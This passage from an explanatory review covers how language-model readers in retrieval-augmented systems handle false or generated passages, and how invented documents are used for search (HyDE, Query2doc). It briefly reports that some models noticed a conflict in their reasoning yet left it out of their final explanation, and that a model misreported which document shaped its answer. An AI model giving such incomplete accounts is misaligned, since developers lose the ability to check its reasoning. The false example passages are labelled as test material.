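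For the other condition, ChatGPT wrote a complete passage in support of a different answer. One question asked who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, a 1714 work by Antonio Vivaldi. ChatGPT attributed it to Yasunori Mitsuda, who is known for video-game music, and every detail in the passage supported that claim, including a made-up interview with Mitsuda and a made-up premiere at La Scala in 2019.

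Models that had kept their answers when shown the simple edits mostly changed them when shown the complete passages. When given two such passages and none supporting its original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%. These figures exclude replies of "uncertain" and come from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity.

Some of these changes were corrections, because the models' original answers were often wrong and the passage sometimes gave the right one. The figures therefore measure how readily a model changes its answer, which is a strength when the new passage is true. Xie and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which a model kept its answer. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, contradicted common sense, or came with a question that strongly suggested its own answer, so models resisted clear, plausible passages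 even less often than they kept their answers overall.

A generator's accidental errors are more like the complete passages than the simple edits, because the generator often adds details that fit its first false claim, as it did in the *Stranger Things* passage.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models still accept many false passages. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each of their own questions, on psychology, economics and health, a language model wrote a short encyclopedia-style article, with references, supporting a wrong option. They also used false passages from two existing benchmarks, ConflictQA and FaithEval.

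One article was about a patient with a stab wound to the chest and inaudible heart sounds. The correct treatment is to drain the fluid pressing on the heart, but the article recommended draining the space around the lungs. The patient's normal breath sounds count against a problem there, but the article dismissed them as potentially deceptive.

The models chose the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the right answer most often. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors, because the questions tested facts that the models had shown they could recall.

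Only about a third of responses pointed out that the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they did this. In their reasoning, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek often identified the conflict, but they left it out of the explanation that came with the answer. A developer who checks only the final text would miss these cases.

The psychology articles misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. In a separate test, the models had to use the health articles in a practical task, such as updating a hospital protocol. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible articles but only about 25% of the most plausible. Luo and colleagues gave the models no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), so their results don't show how much a warning about unreliable passages would help.

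Results for small models are worse. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small reader models gave 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage. Of these answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. Small models store fewer facts, so many of these errors may come from missing knowledge as much as from reliance on the passage. Counting only repetitions of the planted name would miss over a third of the wrong answers.

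Readers can also make the opposite error and reject a source they should follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models' reasoning about what it calls opposing sources. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains, and 96.7% of those on safety and social topics, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. Such suspicion may offer little protection against an invented birthday or songwriter, which does not look like misinformation.

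### Explanations inserted into a question

Most of these experiments use passages that researchers deliberately made false. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) instead inserted whatever explanation a model wrote. They used seven open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and three datasets: medical exam questions from MedQA; history, law and medicine questions from MMLU; and fact-checking claims from DRUID.

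The model wrote a one-sentence explanation, giving additional knowledge, for each sentence in the background to a question. It could see the background but not the question or the answer options. The researchers inserted each explanation after the sentence it concerned and had the model answer with only one explanation at a time. They repeated the procedure with explanations from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-Mini, and with paraphrases, repeated sentences and blank space.

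In one legal question, a motorcyclist who had injured a child told the child's mother that his insurance company would pay the medical expenses. The inserted explanation called the mother's testimony "crucial in establishing the man's admission of liability". Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a promise to pay medical expenses is not admissible to prove liability, so a reader that relied on the explanation would choose a wrong option.

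The effect of the explanations on accuracy follows a simple identity:

new accuracy = old accuracy + corrected − broken

"Corrected" is the share of cases in which the insertion turns a wrong answer into a right one, and "broken" is the share in which it does the reverse. Each question has equal weight, however many sentences its background has. With the models' own explanations, the percentages on MedQA for Llama-8B and Qwen-72B were:

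Llama-8B: 53.6 + 9.4 − 13.7 = 49.3

Qwen-72B: 73.4 + 3.4 − 3.1 = 73.7

Qwen-72B's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points overall, but 6.5% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Llama-8B's explanations corrected many wrong answers but made even more correct ones wrong.

Even a net gain does not prove that the explanations guided the model towards the truth. If a model has many wrong answers that it nearly got right, almost any disturbance will correct some of them. Yu, Heyman and colleagues therefore devised a sign-randomisation test, which works as follows:

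1. Calculate the margin m, which is the log-probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong option. A positive margin means that the model answers correctly.
2. Measure how much each insertion changes the margin.
3. Keep the size of every change but choose its sign at random, then recalculate the corrected and broken shares. Do this 1,000 times to find the range that contains 95% of the results.
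4. The method passes if it corrects more answers than this range would allow and does not break more.

In a made-up case, a model has a margin of −0.4, and an explanation raises it by 0.6 to 0.2, which makes the answer right. If the explanation instead lowered the margin by 0.6, the margin would be −1.0 and the answer would stay wrong. Explanations that contain useful information should raise the margin more often than chance.

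On MedQA, Qwen-72B's explanations passed. They corrected 3.4% of answers, just above the random range of 2.6% to 3.2%, and broke 3.1%, within the random range of 2.8% to 3.4%. Llama-8B's explanations failed because both shares were above their random ranges. They corrected 9.4% of answers (random range 7.8% to 8.7%) and broke 13.7% (random range 10.3% to 11.4%). This can happen when inserted text pushes a model away from its current answer, whether or not that answer is right.

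The models' own explanations passed in 6 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations passed in 8, and blank space passed in 4.

The test is stricter than a developer might want. On MedQA, GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations raised the accuracy of Gemma-4B, a small Google model, from 45.7% to 55.0%. They corrected three times as many answers as they turned from right to wrong, but they failed the test because the share turned wrong, 4.7%, was above the random range. A developer who cares only about the total number of right answers would still see a large improvement. The result would be less acceptable in a medical system where the newly wrong answers could harm patients.

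Yu, Heyman and colleagues did not label the explanations as true or false, so we can't tell from their results how many answers hallucinations broke. On MedQA, blank space broke 12.5% of Llama-8B's answers, almost as many as the model's own explanations did, which suggests that much of the damage had another cause. For Qwen-72B, blank space broke 1.4% of answers and the model's explanations broke 3.1%, so the content of the explanations may have done more of the harm.

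## Why readers favour generated passages over retrieved ones

In most of the experiments on false passages, the reader could check the passage only against its own parametric knowledge. A hybrid system also gives it a retrieved passage to compare, but in tests on models from 2023, readers usually followed the generated passage even when it was wrong. Later work disputes the cause, and some experiments found no such preference.

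### A test in which only one passage is right

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, started from an odd result. Models that answered a question correctly from a retrieved passage sometimes failed when they received a generated passage as well. To find out which passage the reader was using, Tan and colleagues collected questions for which the two passages led to different answers, only one of them correct. They started with 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA, and treated each one as follows:

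1. A dense retriever called Contriever found the highest-ranked Wikipedia passage, which was about 100 words long.
2. A generator wrote a background passage from a prompt like GenRead's, with an added instruction about length. Without that instruction the passages often ran to more than 250 words, and length alone might have swayed the reader. With it, average lengths differed by less than 3%.
3. The reader answered the question twice, once from each passage. The question stayed in the set only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage, which makes it likely that the answer came from there and not from parametric knowledge.
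4. The question also had to have exactly one correct answer among the two, judged by exact match (EM).

About a fifth of the questions passed these filters. The reader then received both passages in random order. In the main test, the same model was both generator and reader, so each model had its own set of conflicts. The table gives EM and the number of questions.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
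|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% of 1,120 | 17.7% of 763 | 94.6% of 1,712 | 19.1% of 681 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% of 1,337 | 14.9% of 857 | 94.1% of 2,389 | 18.5% of 1,042 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2% of 1,441 | 18.6% of 1,336 | 92.1% of 2,982 | 20.3% of 2,091 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% of 1,423 | 21.5% of 1,381 | 81.2% of 3,064 | 22.2% of 2,604 |

When only the retrieved passage was right, the models scored between 15% and 22%, although they had answered all of these questions correctly from that passage alone. Most of the errors repeated the generated passage's false answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 gave that false answer to 73.8% of these questions, the retrieved passage's answer to 17.4%, and something else to 8.8%.

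### Testing the possible causes

To compare preferences across conditions, Tan and colleagues defined a score called DiffGR:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the one the reader gave from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret is the same share for the retrieved passage. The score ignores answers that match neither, and runs from −1, when the reader always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated one. The scores below are for questions on which only the retrieved passage was right, so a perfect reader would score −1.

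One suspect was agreement with parametric knowledge, since a generated passage may simply repeat the answer that the same model would have given without help. Tan and colleagues therefore asked each question once more with no passage, and kept only the cases in which all three answers differed. This left GPT-3.5 with 457 of its 857 questions from Natural Questions. It gave the generated passage's answer to 67.83% of them, the retrieved passage's answer to 12.91%, and its own earlier answer to 0.88%. The score is

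DiffGR = (67.83 − 12.91) / (67.83 + 12.91) = 54.92 / 80.74 = 0.68

The score was 0.66 before the filter, so agreement with the model's own answer cannot be the main cause. For GPT-4, the filter lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.56 on Natural Questions and raised it from 0.63 to 0.69 on TriviaQA. However, the test compares only final answers, and a passage may contradict the model's direct answer but still fit everything else the model has stored about the subject.

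The quality of retrieval made little difference either. With Llama 2 7B, DiffGR was 0.51 for passages from the word-matching retriever BM25 and 0.50 for passages from Contriever. It was still 0.47 for passages that human annotators had marked as the right source. The order of the passages mattered somewhat more. GPT-3.5's DiffGR on TriviaQA was 0.68 when the generated passage came first and 0.56 when the retrieved one did.

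The preference was more clearly linked to a passage's similarity to the question. In one example, the question was which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage opened with "Between 1959 and 1967, the capital of Pakistan was Karachi", which repeats the question's wording but is wrong. According to the retrieved passage, the capital moved temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 1960s and later to Islamabad. A reader has to infer from this that the answer is Rawalpindi, but GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi".

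Tan and colleagues measured this in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together. BERTScore compares meanings, using a small language model. On the TriviaQA questions where the generated passages were wrong, their average Jaccard similarity to the question was 0.37, against 0.18 for the retrieved passages. BERTScore gave 0.90 and 0.86. For each question they then calculated the relative gap between the two passages:

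Δsim = (sim(q, d_gen) − sim(q, d_ret)) / (sim(q, d_gen) + sim(q, d_ret))

The researchers sorted the questions by this gap and split them into five equal groups. DiffGR was generally higher in the groups with larger gaps. This is a correlation, because they could not get models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it. A large gap may also mark questions whose retrieved passage was hard to use for some other reason.

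Tan and colleagues could vary completeness more easily. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into blocks of fixed length, so a retrieved passage can begin or end mid-sentence, while a generated one has an introduction and a conclusion. They compared three kinds of generated passage, all about equally long and equally similar to the question. The first was a complete short text. They made the other two by cutting a long generated text, either at the end of a sentence or at an arbitrary word. The table gives DiffGR for each kind against the same retrieved passages.

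| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cut after a full sentence | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cut at any word | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

A broken last sentence had hardly any effect, but a text that stopped before finishing its argument was much less persuasive in three of the four columns. The experiment did not control for how often a text repeats its answer, which may also differ between a complete short text and the opening of a long one. Every score remained above zero, so completeness explains only part of the preference.

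A complete passage can still be inconsistent. Another question asked what the Allies in the First World War called the defences that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. GPT-3.5's complete passage named the "Westwall" and then dated its construction to between 1936 and 1940, long after that war. The retrieved passage correctly gave "Hindenburg Line" but broke off mid-sentence.

### What the preference costs

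The low scores do not prove that favouring generated passages is a bad policy. A reader given two conflicting passages often cannot determine which is true. If the generated passage is right more often, favouring it is sensible, even though this fails on the questions where the retrieved passage is right.

For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the two halves of the test give

0.9134 × 1,120 + 0.1769 × 763 ≈ 1,023 + 135 = 1,158

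correct answers out of 1,883, or 61.5%. Always following the generated passage would have given 1,120, and always following the retrieved one 763. GPT-4 therefore did slightly better than either fixed rule. A reader that picked the right passage every time would have gained another 725 answers, about 6% of all the Natural Questions items that Tan and colleagues started with. Llama 2 7B had a weaker preference but used it less well. It got about 1,304 answers right, and would have got 1,423 by always following the generated passage.

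Favouring generated passages helps only if the generator is good. Tan and colleagues also gave GPT-4 retrieved passages alongside passages that Llama 2 7B had written. Where the two conflicted, the retrieved passage was right 1,627 times and the generated one 600 times. For 669 of these questions, GPT-4's answer without a passage matched neither passage, and the retrieved passage was right for 545 of them. GPT-4 gave the retrieved answer to 144 of those 545 (26.4%). Even if it answered the other 124 questions correctly, it would have got 268 right, compared with 545 if it had always followed the retrieved passage.

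GPT-4's preference for generated passages suited the ones it wrote itself, but it kept that preference when it read those of a much weaker generator. This is easier to explain as a response to how the passages were written than as a judgement about their reliability. Even GPT-4's own passages were right less often than retrieved ones in some cases. On Natural Questions, where its answer without a passage matched neither passage, the retrieved passage was right in 342 cases and the generated one in 254. On TriviaQA, the retrieved passage was right in 180 such cases and the generated one in 259, so disagreement with the model's direct answer does not reliably show that the generated passage is the worse choice.

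A developer can count how often generated and retrieved passages are right on past questions, which the reader cannot do. The developer can also check the generated passage against retrieved ones before the reader answers, as the COMBO method does.

### A taste for its own text or for model-written text

Tan and colleagues tested all 16 pairings of their four models as generator and reader, and every reader favoured the generated passages whichever model wrote them. A preference for their own writing therefore doesn't fully explain the result, and using a different model as the generator in a hybrid system would probably not avoid the problem. Three of the four readers did prefer their own passages most strongly, while Llama 2 7B most often followed those of the larger Llama 2 13B.

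Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these pairings. The average DiffGR was 0.595 for a reader's own passages and 0.447 for other models' passages. None of the 24 possible assignments of the readers' labels produced a larger gap, so the p-value is 1/24 (0.042), the lowest possible with four models. But readers also favoured passages from the same developer's other model (0.555 on average) over passages from the other developer (0.393). Żatuchin notes that a model's own passage usually restates what the model already believes, so this experiment cannot separate a preference for its own text from agreement with the content.

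Tan and colleagues' filtered results suggest that agreement explains only some of the gap. For questions where the reader's direct answer matched neither passage, the averages are 0.57 for a reader's own passages and 0.47 for others', which shrinks the gap from about 0.15 to 0.10. Each pairing had its own set of questions, which could also account for a difference of that size.

Żatuchin looked for the same effect in data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models, none released after 2024, had chosen between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. All five strongly favoured some model-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. But a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's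 general habits would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. The data would probably have revealed a difference of five points, but not one of two or three. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, declares a competing interest.

Estimates of self-preference in models that grade answers have also fallen. A model that is unsure which of two answers is better may seem to favour its own when it is only guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used judgements of other models' answers as a baseline for this uncertainty. When they repeated four well-known studies, the uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

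Using a different generator is therefore unlikely to remove the reader's preference. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that retrievers can also come to favour generated text, depending on their training data.

### Experiments that found no preference

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Tan and colleagues'. They took 1,000 questions with human-written passages from Natural Questions and another 1,000 from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrased each passage and invented a plausible false answer. The researchers could then put either the true or the false answer into any version of the passage, give a reader model two versions, and see which answer it gave.

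When the human passage was true and the reader's own paraphrase was false, the readers followed the human passage in 67% to 81% of cases. When the human passage was false and the reader's own was true, they followed their own at nearly the same rate, with a difference of less than 0.7 percentage points for each model and dataset. This is good evidence that authorship alone did not affect which passage these readers followed. It is weaker evidence for the paper's further suggestion that hallucinations are less likely to influence later answers, since the readers still followed their own false passage in about a fifth to a third of the conflicts.

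The readers' success depended partly on what they already knew. Chen, Jin and colleagues asked each model every question five times without a passage. On the questions that GPT-3.5 never answered correctly, it chose the true passage about 59% of the time, not far above chance. Llama 2 chose it 57% of the time on MS MARCO but 75% on Natural Questions, which is surprising for questions it could not answer. The false passages may have been easier to spot because the researchers swapped only the answer, so the rest of the passage still described the true one. Xie and colleagues found that models often resisted simple edits of this kind.

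The two experiments also produced their generated passages differently. Tan and colleagues' generator wrote each passage to answer the question. Chen, Jin and colleagues' models paraphrased an existing passage, which removes most of the differences in focus and completeness that Tan and colleagues identified as causes. In a smaller test, Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human passages in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO.

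That result fits the idea that readers favour text written for the question, whoever wrote it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Llama 2 chose the tailored passages only 38% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, and the test used 100 passages from each collection. Both passages also contained the right answer, so the researchers had to ask the reader which one it had used. A model's reports about what it used can be unreliable. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had influenced its answer most, then removed the documents one at a time to measure their influence. The model had identified the most influential document for only 26% of questions.

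### Results on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Tan and colleagues' test on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent repeat, *Align Documents to Questions* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), used two small open-weight models from 2024. When the retrieved passage was correct and the generated one was incorrect, Llama 3 8B answered 19.4% of the Natural Questions conflicts and 17.2% of the TriviaQA conflicts correctly. Mistral 7B answered 16.1% and 14.2% correctly. These scores are close to those of the 2023 models.

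Li and colleagues then changed the style of the retrieved passage. Their system, QREAM, gives a model the question, the retrieved text and a few examples of background passages written for unrelated questions, and asks it to rewrite the retrieved text in the style of the examples. They trained a small rewriting model on the rewrites that led a reader to the correct answer and whose statements were supported by the original. With rewritten passages, Llama 3's score on the Natural Questions conflicts rose from 19.4% to 77.4%, and Mistral's from 16.1% to 72.6%.

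This is the strongest evidence that presentation matters, because the underlying source stayed the same. But it does not isolate style. The rewriter sees the question, so it can find the answer in the retrieved text and state it plainly, leaving the reader less to work out. The test also covered only conflicts in which the retrieved passage was right. When the generated passage is right, a reader that prefers the rewritten one might reject the correct passage more often. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the small model's rewrites, 9.2% of statements had no support in the retrieved text, compared with 33.7% in wholly generated passages.

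The preference for generated passages does far less harm on ordinary questions, where the generated and retrieved passages often agree. Llama 3 answered 42.6% of Natural Questions correctly with retrieved passages, 39.1% with a generated one and 41.8% with both. On TriviaQA, using both gave the best result, at 68.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, but only on ordinary questions. Rewriting the retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 43.8% to 46.6% on Natural Questions, and from 40.8% to 45.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. These results show that a newer reader can benefit from better presentation, but not which one it would follow when a generated passage and a retrieved passage conflict. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and other 2026 models accepted many false articles, but their experiments did not include a correct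 passage for comparison.

Other work shows that some 2025 models respond to repetition as well as to evidence. Naphade collected web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and gave models up to ten that opposed their initial answer. For Qwen3-32B, different documents changed the answer in 67.3% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 73.7%. The other three models, including one from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, showed the same pattern. But when the answer changed, it took more paraphrases than separate documents (an average of 1.95 against 1.34 for Qwen3), so an extra paraphrase was not necessarily more persuasive than an extra document.

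Asking a generator for several passages is risky because ten versions of one hallucination can look like ten pieces of evidence. Labelling each passage with its source might help the reader discount the generated ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked types of source by credibility in a highly consistent order when passages disagreed, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse their preference.

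### Why readers do better on paraphrased evidence

A preference for generated passages would make more sense if their form helped readers to find correct answers. Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, argue that it does. A retriever can return only passages that exist in its collection, and the most useful passage for a particular question may never have been written. They express this with the same sum over passages that underlies GenRead:

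p(a|q) = Σ_{c ∈ V*} p(a|q, c) p(c|q) ≈ Σ_{c ∈ Z} p(a|q, c) p(c|q) ≈ Σ_{c ∈ TopK(Z, q)} p(a|q, c) p(c|q)

V* is the set of all possible texts, Z is the document collection, and TopK(Z, q) is the handful of passages that the retriever returns for question q. The first approximation leaves out every text outside the collection, a loss that Lee and colleagues call knowledge corpus error. The second leaves out passages that the retriever ranked too low. A better retriever can reduce only the second error, but a generator can reduce the first because it can write any text.

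To look for this error, the researchers started with passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence, so that poor retrieval could not affect the result. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's first Claude model were given each question and paraphrased its passages, then answered from both the originals and the paraphrases. Average scores rose by 3.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, 4.8 on HotpotQA and 8.0 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated reasoning steps. The paper reports these as gains of 10% to 13%, relative to the scores on the original passages.

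On the fourth benchmark, the science test QASC, scores fell by 7.0 points. Its passages were short facts that its creators had already selected for each question, so there was little to improve. The questions were also multiple choice, and the paraphrases included distracting material about the wrong options.

Lee and colleagues give three reasons for the gains. A paraphrase can leave out irrelevant text, such as the plot summary around an actor's name. It can also join facts from separate passages. For a question about whose death the spirit in a US military unit's logo foretells, the paraphrase combined a passage identifying the spirit as a banshee with another explaining that a banshee heralds the death of a family member. Finally, a paraphrase can add common sense. When asked whether Bruce Lee was absent from the University of Washington's 1964 graduation ceremony, Claude noted that he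 had dropped out early that year and "probably did not attend".

That last example is an answer more than a paraphrase. If the paraphrasing model works out the answer, the reader only has to copy it, and its score then depends on how good the other model is. The scores on HotpotQA and StrategyQA suggest that this happened:

| Reader and benchmark | Original passage | GPT-3.5's paraphrase | Claude's paraphrase |
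|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 36.3 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude, HotpotQA | 47.6 | 50.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-3.5, StrategyQA | 54.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
| Claude, StrategyQA | 68.9 | 75.5 | 76.5 |

GPT-3.5 gained about two points on each benchmark when it read its own paraphrases, but 16 points on StrategyQA when it read Claude's, which brought it roughly level with Claude reading the original passages. Claude gained seven or eight points from its own paraphrases, so restating the evidence can help even without a stronger model. However, a wrong inference in the paraphrase can mislead the reader, as it can in written-out reasoning.

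A larger comparison found that wording matters much less. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) used 2,391 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia pages, at least one of which contained the answer. They gave four readers the same pages in 14 forms, including the original text, extracts, summaries, paraphrases and lists of facts. For each form, they also measured answer retention, which is whether a page known to contain the answer still supported it after the change.

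Accuracy depended mainly on how well a version of the passage retained the answer. When retention was high, wording, structure and length had little effect, and versions tailored to the question were not consistently better than others. Readers also did not favour model-written versions. Ross and colleagues therefore argue that earlier gains from rewriting may partly reflect how well each method preserved the answer.

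Their experiment did not pair a true passage with a false one, which may be why its results differ from Tan and colleagues'. A reader given only one answer can extract it about as well from a clumsy passage as from a polished one. When two passages give different answers, the reader has to choose between them, and a direct, complete passage has an advantage even if its answer is false.

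## Invented documents used to search for real ones

If reader models tend to follow generated passages, a developer can avoid the problem by using those passages only for search. The generator writes a passage, the retriever uses it as all or part of a search query, and the reader answers from the existing documents that the search returns.

Searching with an invented document is a form of query expansion, which means adding text to a query so that the retriever finds more relevant documents. People type short queries, and the pages that answer them may use different words. A generated answer is usually closer to those pages in vocabulary, length and style than the query is, even if the answer is wrong.

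### HyDE

Most dense retrievers learn from many queries paired with relevant documents. Such pairs are expensive to collect, so Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, used a version of Contriever that had learned from documents alone. It can recognise that two documents are similar, but is less good at matching a short question to the page that answers it. Their method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), therefore converts the question into documents first:

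1. The generator receives the query with an instruction such as "Please write a passage to answer the question". It writes N passages, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The encoder f turns each passage, and the query itself, into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding).
3. The software averages these N + 1 vectors.
4. The retriever compares the average with the vector of every document in the collection and returns the closest matches.

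In symbols, with q for the query and d̂_k for the k-th invented passage, the search vector is

v = [f(d̂_1) + … + f(d̂_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

and the score of a real document d is the product v · f(d).

Gao and colleagues measured the results with nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear among the first ten results, especially near the top. On the web queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, a standard test set, HyDE raised Contriever's score from 44.5 to 61.3. On the 2020 set, it raised the score from 42.1 to 57.9. BM25, which matches words, scored 50.6 on the 2019 set and 48.0 on the 2020 set.

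The invented passages can contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter these out. The encoder has to compress a whole passage into a fixed-length vector, which cannot hold everything. They argue that the vector keeps the topic and the kind of answer but loses the specific details.

Averaging may also help. In a simplified model that ignores the query's own vector, each passage's vector is a shared part t plus a part e_k for its individual details:

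v = t + (e_1 + … + e_N) / N

If the details vary independently across N passages, averaging shrinks their combined size in proportion to 1/√N, so with four passages it is half what it would be with one. But averaging does not reduce a wrong name that the generator repeats in every passage, because that name is part of what the passages share.

The experiments measured only the final rankings, so they did not directly test whether the encoder filters out false details. HyDE's score varied with the model that wrote the passages. On the 2019 queries, it was 48.9 with an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, 53.8 with a 52-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and 61.3 with InstructGPT. Larger models may have made fewer factual errors, but they may also have written more relevant passages. When Gao and colleagues used a version of Contriever trained on labelled queries, InstructGPT's passages raised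 its score from 62.1 to 67.4, while FLAN-T5's lowered it to 60.2.

### Query2doc

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, showed a model four examples of queries with passages that answer them, and had it write one passage for each new query. They then added the passage to the query instead of averaging vectors. For BM25, the new query is

q⁺ = concat({q} × 5, d′)

where d′ is the generated passage and "concat" means joining the texts end to end. The query appears five times because the passage is much longer and would otherwise outweigh it. For a dense retriever, the query appears once, followed by a separator and the passage.

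The table gives BM25's nDCG@10 for the query, the passage and the combination.

| Search text | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 51.2 | 47.7 |
| Generated passage only | 48.7 | 44.5 |
| Query five times, then the passage | 66.2 | 62.9 |

The generated passage was a slightly worse search query than the user's own words, but combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Dense retrievers that already worked well gained less. E5's score, for example, rose from 74.3 to 74.9 on the 2019 queries. The method also slowed searches because generating a passage took more than two seconds.

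One query was about who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. The generated passage correctly named Randy Newman and the song "It's a Jungle Out There", but wrongly stated that the series had used it since its premiere in 2002. The song became the theme in the second season, in 2003. The false date did little harm to the search because the passage shared the singer's name and the song title with the relevant document. A model that answered from the passage itself could have repeated the false date.

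### A wrong name in each kind of search

The *Stranger Things* passage names the wrong victim, Will Byers instead of Benny Hammond.

BM25 gives a page points for each query word it contains, and more points for rare words. "Byers" and "Demogorgon" are rare, so pages that contain them rank higher. Nearly all of those pages are about the series, and they should include the one on the first episode, "The Vanishing of Will Byers". The reader would then see a real plot summary in which Benny dies. Because of the wrong name, the right page misses only the extra points that "Benny" and "Hammond" would have given it.

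A vector search represents the whole passage as one vector instead of scoring its words separately. That vector would mostly reflect the passage's subject, a death in a supernatural television series, and the choice of victim would probably shift it only slightly. The closest documents should again be plot summaries from the series.

A name from an unrelated field could do more damage, as in the passage that credited Vivaldi's opera *Orlando finto pazzo* to the video-game composer Yasunori Mitsuda. The passage contains the opera's title once and Mitsuda's name three times. In a made-up calculation, BM25 gives a matching page 24 points for each use of the title and 18 for each use of the name. If each page contains only its own subject's words, the opera's page scores 24 and Mitsuda's page scores 54.

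| Search text | Page on the opera | Page on Mitsuda |
|---|---|---|
| Query once, then the passage | 2 × 24 = 48 | 3 × 18 = 54 |
| Query five times, then the passage | 6 × 24 = 144 | 3 × 18 = 54 |

Repeating the query keeps the opera's page at the top of the results. HyDE gives the query less weight, because the query's vector is only one of the N + 1 in the average. If every invented passage described Mitsuda's career, the average could move towards video-game music. The false details would then have changed the topic, which the encoder is supposed to keep.

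Even a failed search is less likely to mislead the reader than the invented passage is. Real pages about Mitsuda are unlikely to credit him with a Vivaldi opera, so the reader would lack evidence rather than have false evidence. This protection is weaker if the collection contains false or generated documents.

### Knowledge leakage

Some of the gains may have come from passages that reproduced relevant evidence from the generator's training data. In those cases, the retriever only had to find a document that closely resembled the passage. Yoon, Jung and colleagues call this knowledge leakage in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025).

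They tested it on fact-checking, where a system retrieves evidence for or against a claim and a model then gives a verdict. They used 6,666 claims from FEVER, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, 693 from SciFact, which uses abstracts of scientific papers, and 3,563 from AVeriTeC, which uses web documents. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote passages for both HyDE and Query2doc. The researchers then divided the claims as follows:

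1. Split each passage into sentences and remove any that merely repeat the claim.
2. Pair every remaining sentence with every piece of gold evidence, meaning the evidence that human annotators had marked as correct.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini judge whether the evidence entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Call the claim "matched" if the evidence entails at least one sentence, and "unmatched" otherwise.

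For instance, one claim was that US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had fought cancer for decades. The generated passage gave diagnoses in 1999 and 2009, the same years as in the gold evidence.

When GPT-4o-mini was the generator, between 40% and 84% of claims were matched, depending on the dataset and method. The table shows its Recall@5, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the first five results.

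| Dataset and method | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched claims | Expansion, unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
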